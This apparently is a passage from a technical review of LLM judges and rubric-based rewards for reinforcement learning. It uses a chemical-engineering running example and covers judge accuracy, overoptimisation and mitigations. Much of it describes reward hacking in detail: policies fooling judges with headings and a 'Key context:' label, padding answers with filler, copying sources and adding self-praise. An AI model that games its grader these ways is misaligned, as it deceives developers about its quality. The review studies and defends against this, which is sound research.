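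The model's total marks for each student correlated with the assistants' totals, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. For the six individual problems, R² was between 0.61 and 0.85. The totals match better because marks too high on one problem partly cancel marks too low on another. This doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where each answer is graded separately.

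The exam had 46 parts, and the model's reliability depended on what a part asked for. The last column corrects the F1 score for the number of possible marks $n$:

$$F1_{\text{normed}} = \frac{F1 - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing.

| Type of answer | Parts in the exam | Exactly the same mark | Normed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 1 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Short text | 6 | 74% | 0.55 |
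| Reaction equation | 3 | 66% | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Numerical | 18 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Symbolic formula | 3 | 65% | 0.31 |
| Drawing | 1 | 56% | 0.13 |
| Graph | 1 | 33% | −0.10 |

Exact agreement is a demanding test, because marks came in quarter-point steps and a one-step difference counts as a failure. The model still marked text better than calculations. In engineering, a program could check many of the calculations, leaving the judge mostly with text. The judge would need flowsheets in written form, because the model read graphs and drawings poorly. In one case, it mistook the energy axis of a diagram for an electron and gave a correct answer no marks.

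The model also gave full marks to a reaction equation whose charges didn't balance. In 20% of the parts that received full marks from the model, the assistants had given a lower mark, by about 0.6 points on average. The average part was worth about 1.3 points, so these differences were not small. A policy trained on such marks would receive the highest reward for some answers with real mistakes.

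Some disagreements arose because the assistants often gave partial credit for a serious attempt, which the marking scheme didn't fully specify. One assistant also seems to have misread a student's Ti (titanium) as Tl (thallium) and given full credit for a wrong answer that the model correctly marked wrong. Only one assistant graded each part, so Cvengros and Kortemeyer's results don't show whether a second assistant would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

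The researchers conclude that the unfiltered marks might be good enough for a low-stakes quiz but not for an exam. They suggest passing doubtful marks to a person. For example, accepting the model's marks only where it gave at least half credit would leave it grading 47% of the parts and people grading the rest. This filter protects students from losing marks unfairly, but it is wrong for training, where the greater danger is a high score for a wrong answer.

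### Experts' criteria in the hands of non-experts

A model judge can be useful without matching an expert, because a developer who can't afford experts might otherwise hire people without the training. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a model with both kinds of grader in biology. Three biologists with doctorates had graded 48 long answers, using a list of 1 to 22 points written for each question. GPT-4.1 and three research assistants with at most an introductory college course in biology then graded the same answers from the same lists.

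On average, GPT-4.1's grades differed from the experts' by 0.120 of the scale and the assistants' grades by 0.187, or about 1.2 and 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's lead shrank to 0.015 and could have been due to chance. In a second comparison, on school essays, the model's lead was 0.03 and statistically significant. The model also cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

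This supports using a judge in place of untrained graders once experts have written the criteria. It is weaker evidence for replacing the biologists, because Dev and colleagues averaged the three biologists' grades and didn't report how much they differed. The answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a stronger model's.

The report also tested whether to give a judge all the criteria at once or one per call. The table gives the judge's average distance from the experts' grades in biology, so lower is better.

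| Judge | All criteria at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

Separate checks helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating based on the whole rubric worked better in training than separate verdicts. Splitting the work into more calls may not be worthwhile for a capable judge.

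### How well judges of 2026 apply criteria

The judges in these studies were GPT-4, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) tests more recent judges. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing a model's output with one yes-or-no criterion. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items and settled the rest by checking the evidence again.

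The table shows the balanced accuracy of the human annotators and of six of the 18 models tested.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

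The best model judge in each field was about as accurate as the human graders, even though the comparison favours the graders because only their labels set the standard. Where the two groups of graders agreed, both presumably counted as right, and where they disagreed, one of them had to be right. With 90.4% agreement, their average accuracy therefore comes to about 95%, even if both groups sometimes misread an output in the same way.

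Errors still add up over a whole rubric. If a judge gets each verdict right 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it would grade about 66% of answers without a mistake using an average-length rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, and 45% using the longer Dr. SCI rubrics.

Judges' reliability also depends on the type of criterion. On research reports, GPT-5.4 reached 95.1% on format but only 86.4% on logic. Most of the other judges showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed none. So the results from newer judges still give some support to the sceptics' worry about appearance over substance, but far less than the Polish exam would suggest.

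#### Batching and majority voting

Checking each criterion in a separate call takes a lot of compute because the judge has to read the whole output every time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that batching several criteria into one call saves compute but makes the verdicts less accurate. That seems to conflict with the RAND result for larger models. This may be because RAND measured total scores, where a point wrongly given can cancel a point wrongly withheld, while the paper's benchmark, RuVerBench, checks every verdict.

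Majority voting collects several verdicts from the judge on the same criterion and keeps the most common one. It made judges more reliable, but each additional vote helped less. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority of three votes would be right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. If half of its errors instead came from criteria it misjudges every time, a majority of three would be right 94% of the time, and no number of votes could raise that above 95%.

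Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran their grader on the chemistry exam five times and estimated that averaging the runs would raise the consistency of its marks on individual parts from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 means that repeated gradings would give identical marks. Consistent marks can still be wrong, because a grader that always mistakes the energy axis for an electron would give that answer the same wrong mark every time.

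#### What these criteria leave out

RuVerBench tests whether a judge can apply a clear criterion, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is good. Its developers removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. They would probably have kept "explains how the plant gets past the azeotrope" in a rubric for the ethanol question, but removed "chooses a drying method that suits the plant", because the right choice depends on facts that the question doesn't give.

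None of these studies had engineers check a judge's verdicts. The closest measurement in chemical engineering is the modest correlation between AI and human scores on PSE-Bench. The judges may not be the main cause of the disagreement, because half of each AI score came from text similarity. After checking a sample of its verdicts, a developer could use a recent judge for the clear criteria with some confidence. For choosing between workable designs, the closest evidence is the study of dietitians and psychologists, in which an older judge agreed more with lay people than with the experts.

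## Whether a score keeps its meaning when a model is trained on it

A judge that agrees with engineers on a fixed set of answers can still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the answers. Suppose a judge rejects every wrong ethanol design except those presented as based on a supplier's test data. If 2% of the policy's wrong designs include this claim at first, the judge's specificity is 98%. But when only one design in a group of sixteen wrong ones includes the claim, GRPO reinforces that design as strongly as it can. Once 60% of the wrong designs include the claim, the same judge's specificity on the policy's answers is 40%.

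*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a blog post, describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to answer in a style with headings, bullet points, bold text and the label "Key context:". Training runs with three other models and with every other mix of rewards in the same series looked normal, so checking the judge on their answers would probably have given no warning.

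Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for learned reward models in 2022, using a "gold" score to represent true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the gold score rises to a peak and then falls as training continues.

The same curve appeared with rubrics when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate, harder set of questions. The scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's then climbed to 72% while Claude's fell. On science questions, the scores Claude gave dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, every science answer ran to the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings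 and placeholder lists.

Claude might simply be the stricter judge, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

The most detailed study of this problem is Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

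A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in each field.

To see what training did to the judges' reliability, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

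$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion. Otherwise, $N_k$ and $J_k$ are 0. The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions.

Suppose the judge first credits an ethanol answer only for naming the azeotrope. At the next checkpoint, it also gives 3 points for the mass balance and 2 for solvent recovery. The exploitation rate counts only new credit, so it excludes the azeotrope. If the panel accepts the mass balance but unanimously rejects solvent recovery, the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

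| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak judge was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. Using a larger policy didn't help. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

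The rate is an imperfect measure of hacking because it can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. The policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria pass by chance, and the judge's mistakes are probably overrepresented among these passes. When real improvement slows, chance passes make up more of the new credit, which can raise the rate.

The scores are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

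#### How the judges gave undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the training judge gave credit for 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe the error in each case, then a smaller model to sort the descriptions into three types.

| Type of failure | Share | Example from the study | Equivalent for the ethanol question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | The criterion requires at least three items, each explained. The judge accepts an answer that mentions several. | The criterion asks for the azeotrope and its composition. The answer gives no composition. |
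| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it. The answer gives no reason. | The answer proposes molecular sieves. The judge also credits it for explaining how the plant dries the beds. |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The answer covers the right topic but doesn't make the specific claim. | The answer says that ethanol and water are hard to separate. The judge credits it for naming the azeotrope. |

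The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A developer who uses a better judge can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

The rubric's author can prevent many mistakes of the first type by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones. RuVerBench left out compound criteria, so newer judges' high accuracies on that benchmark don't reflect the most common failure here.

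### A correct verdict on an incomplete rubric

A policy can also raise its score even when the judge makes no mistakes. An ethanol design that meets every criterion in the earlier rubric would still earn full marks if it also vented ethanol vapour beside a fired heater, because no criterion covers that.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from judge error by keeping the same judges and changing their instructions. The panel of three judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

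| Panel's average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. In the error-list experiment, where the judge could only find faults, the policy's answers became shorter.

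The 78.4% figure may overstate the damage, because the instructions for grading without the rubric favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of five qualities to rate, and judges had to place an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter accurate one. That advice is sensible for medicine, but without it judges might have preferred the untrained model less often.

The effect was also smaller in science and on HealthBench questions. In science, the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A better judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, which was 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge.

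The medical model's HealthBench score rose over the same training run, even though the panel, judging without a rubric, rated its answers to those questions lower. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards including content, so a benchmark like this can miss the harm that rubric training does. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported for rubric rewards may have come with the same harm.

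#### Copied text and filler

Adding irrelevant facts to an answer can similarly raise a reward for factual accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the training method FactGRPO, whose main reward term is $S/(1+T)$. $S$ counts the claims that the evidence supports, and $T$ is presumably the total number of claims. An ethanol answer with four claims, two of them supported, would score 2/5, or 0.40. Adding sixteen true but irrelevant facts about ethanol would raise that to 18/21, or 0.86. The trained model learned to add this kind of filler. Its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on SimpleQA but dropped sharply on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

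Copying is another way to earn such a reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that write long answers from retrieved documents and are rewarded for staying faithful to them. The models raised their reward by copying the source text, and common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. The paper cites earlier research on search engines that write answers, where readers tended to find answers with more copying less useful. An engineer who asks why a sieve bed keeps failing could get accurate handbook text that doesn't diagnose the fault.

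### A stopping signal from the policy itself

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer can stop there, but the training judge's score doesn't show where the peak is. In every run trained with the weak judge, that score was highest at or near the end. Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models would reveal the peak but would be expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

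$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns the answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. If $\ell_{\text{without}}$ is −0.9 and $\ell_{\text{with}}$ is −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

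The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Both losses are modest on a 100-point scale, so the main benefit of stopping at the gap's peak may be reduced computing time.

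The signal depends on the policy writing good answers when it has the rubric in its prompt. It did so here even before training, scoring 75% in medicine and 65% in science, far above any score it reached without the rubric. Many criteria state the fact they check for, so giving the policy the rubric is close to giving it the answer.

For the same reason, the gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the panel without the rubric still preferred the untrained model. An engineering policy could satisfy every criterion on solvent recovery and still recommend venting the vapour beside the heater, and the gap would not show the problem.

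### Attempts to make the reward harder to exploit

#### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a new random selection of criteria from each rubric at every step before calculating the reward. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on steps where that criterion is removed. The same criteria apply to all answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

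The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The best checkpoint without dropout scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

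In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than choosing each one to drop independently, because a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group scored lower than the ordinary method. These comparisons used only one run per setting.

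In engineering, a developer who samples rubric criteria at each training step should always include those that penalize fatal errors. With the full ethanol rubric, the thorough answer that wrongly claims an ordinary column is enough had an advantage of +0.42. On a step that omits the criterion against that claim, the answer earns full marks and its advantage rises to +1.13.

#### Attacking the rubric before training

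*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times.

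In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the revision adds a check on the location.

On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics from RubricArmor gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an answer, RubricArmor's figure was 71.7%.

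The researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 questions and measured each in five ways, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 28.9% to 33.6%, while the best rival reached 32.4%. The researchers call the length- and style-adjusted results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

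They also warn that the second judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. In chemical engineering, the attacker would also be limited by what it knows. A model that doesn't know phenol and aniline form an azeotrope is unlikely to exploit a rubric that omits it. An engineer could write the attacking answers instead. At 15 minutes per design, writing a bad design that passes for each of 50 rubrics would take about 12 hours.

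#### Planting a known bias

A method for detecting reward hacking is hard to test when nobody knows when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known bias to the reward. They add 0.5 to an answer's reward if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. They use the score without the bonus to track quality.

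Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following task, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words, but less likely to contain self-praise. A policy may therefore exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. In engineering, a judge's bias toward equipment tables would probably cause problems earlier than a bias toward blessings.

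The damage could be large. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But some tests that rely on a model judge did not reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5 despite being far better at following instructions.

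Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads a training log, with each question, answer and score, and looks for the step where hacking began. Because they planted the bias, they can determine the correct step and check the agent's answer against it. A developer could test a monitoring system the same way before a real run. A detector that finds planted self-praise may still miss an error in thermodynamics, so a chemical engineer should choose some of the biases to plant, such as a bonus for designs that treat a mixture as ideal.

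### When the true score comes from another model

Most of these experiments use another model's verdict as the measure of true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues recognised this problem and compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had graded about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria that experts passed and those they failed, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

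| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, when unanimous in rejecting | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong judge it was meant to check, so when the strong judge credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, an expert could side with either. The panel's advantage over the weak judge was clearer, but still only four to six points.

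Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Agreement with experts looks much lower, but it was measured differently and on different answers. Experts also disagree with each other, which lowers any judge's agreement with them. Still, the three models on the panel may share some mistakes that experts wouldn't make.

The expert check also used a fixed set of answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. None came from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to raise a judge's score. If such training produced a style that all three panel models overrate, this check would not detect it.

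A panel of judge models from several developers only partly reduces the risk. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long research reports, describes a case where three judges all preferred the wrong report for its recent citations and concrete figures, although a third of the rubric's weight was for an explanation that only the other report gave. According to the paper, combining model families can in principle reduce errors specific to one family, but the most common failure, in which judges apply their own standards instead of the rubric's, persists whichever judge is used.

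*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a trained model may refuse to give a correct answer it could otherwise produce, because its judge wrongly treated answers of that kind as doubtful. The paper also found that a jury of judges does not remove this bias if its members share it. In engineering, training with such judges could teach a model to avoid sound but unusual designs.

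The second judge probably overrated some of the same answers as the first, yet the scores in these papers still diverged, which makes the evidence that hacking occurs more convincing. This shared leniency weakens the evidence for repairs, because a method that narrows the gap between the two judges may have produced better answers or answers that both overrate.

### What an independent check would need

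Yang and colleagues, whose survey warned of correlated errors between models, propose evaluating the feedback separately from the policy's ability. For a chemical engineering policy, this means asking engineers who had no part in writing the rubrics to assess answers from several stages of training. The engineers shouldn't know which stage an answer came from or how the judge scored it.

Human graders would first compare answers without the rubric and note any fatal errors, then apply the rubric criterion by criterion. If they reject criteria that the judge credited, the judge graded them wrongly. If they agree with the judge on the criteria but still prefer the earlier answer, the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the same two problems using a panel instead of people.

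Engineers could detect a large decline with relatively little grading. At 15 minutes per answer, comparing the trained and untrained models' answers to 50 questions would take one engineer 25 hours. If three engineers each graded every answer, it would take 75 hours in total. If they preferred the untrained model 78% of the time, the margin of error would be about 11 points, small enough to rule out an even split. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 400 questions, or 200 hours for each engineer.

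If the developer used the first set of questions to choose a stopping point or compare repairs, the final measurement would need new ones. Picking the run that engineers liked best also selects for whatever those engineers overrate, though far less strongly than thousands of training steps do.

Simulation can provide a second check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The developer could simulate the policy's designs at each checkpoint and record what share meet their targets, keeping the results out of the reward. If the judge's score kept rising while that share stayed flat or fell, the developer would have good reason to stop the run and have an engineer read the answers.
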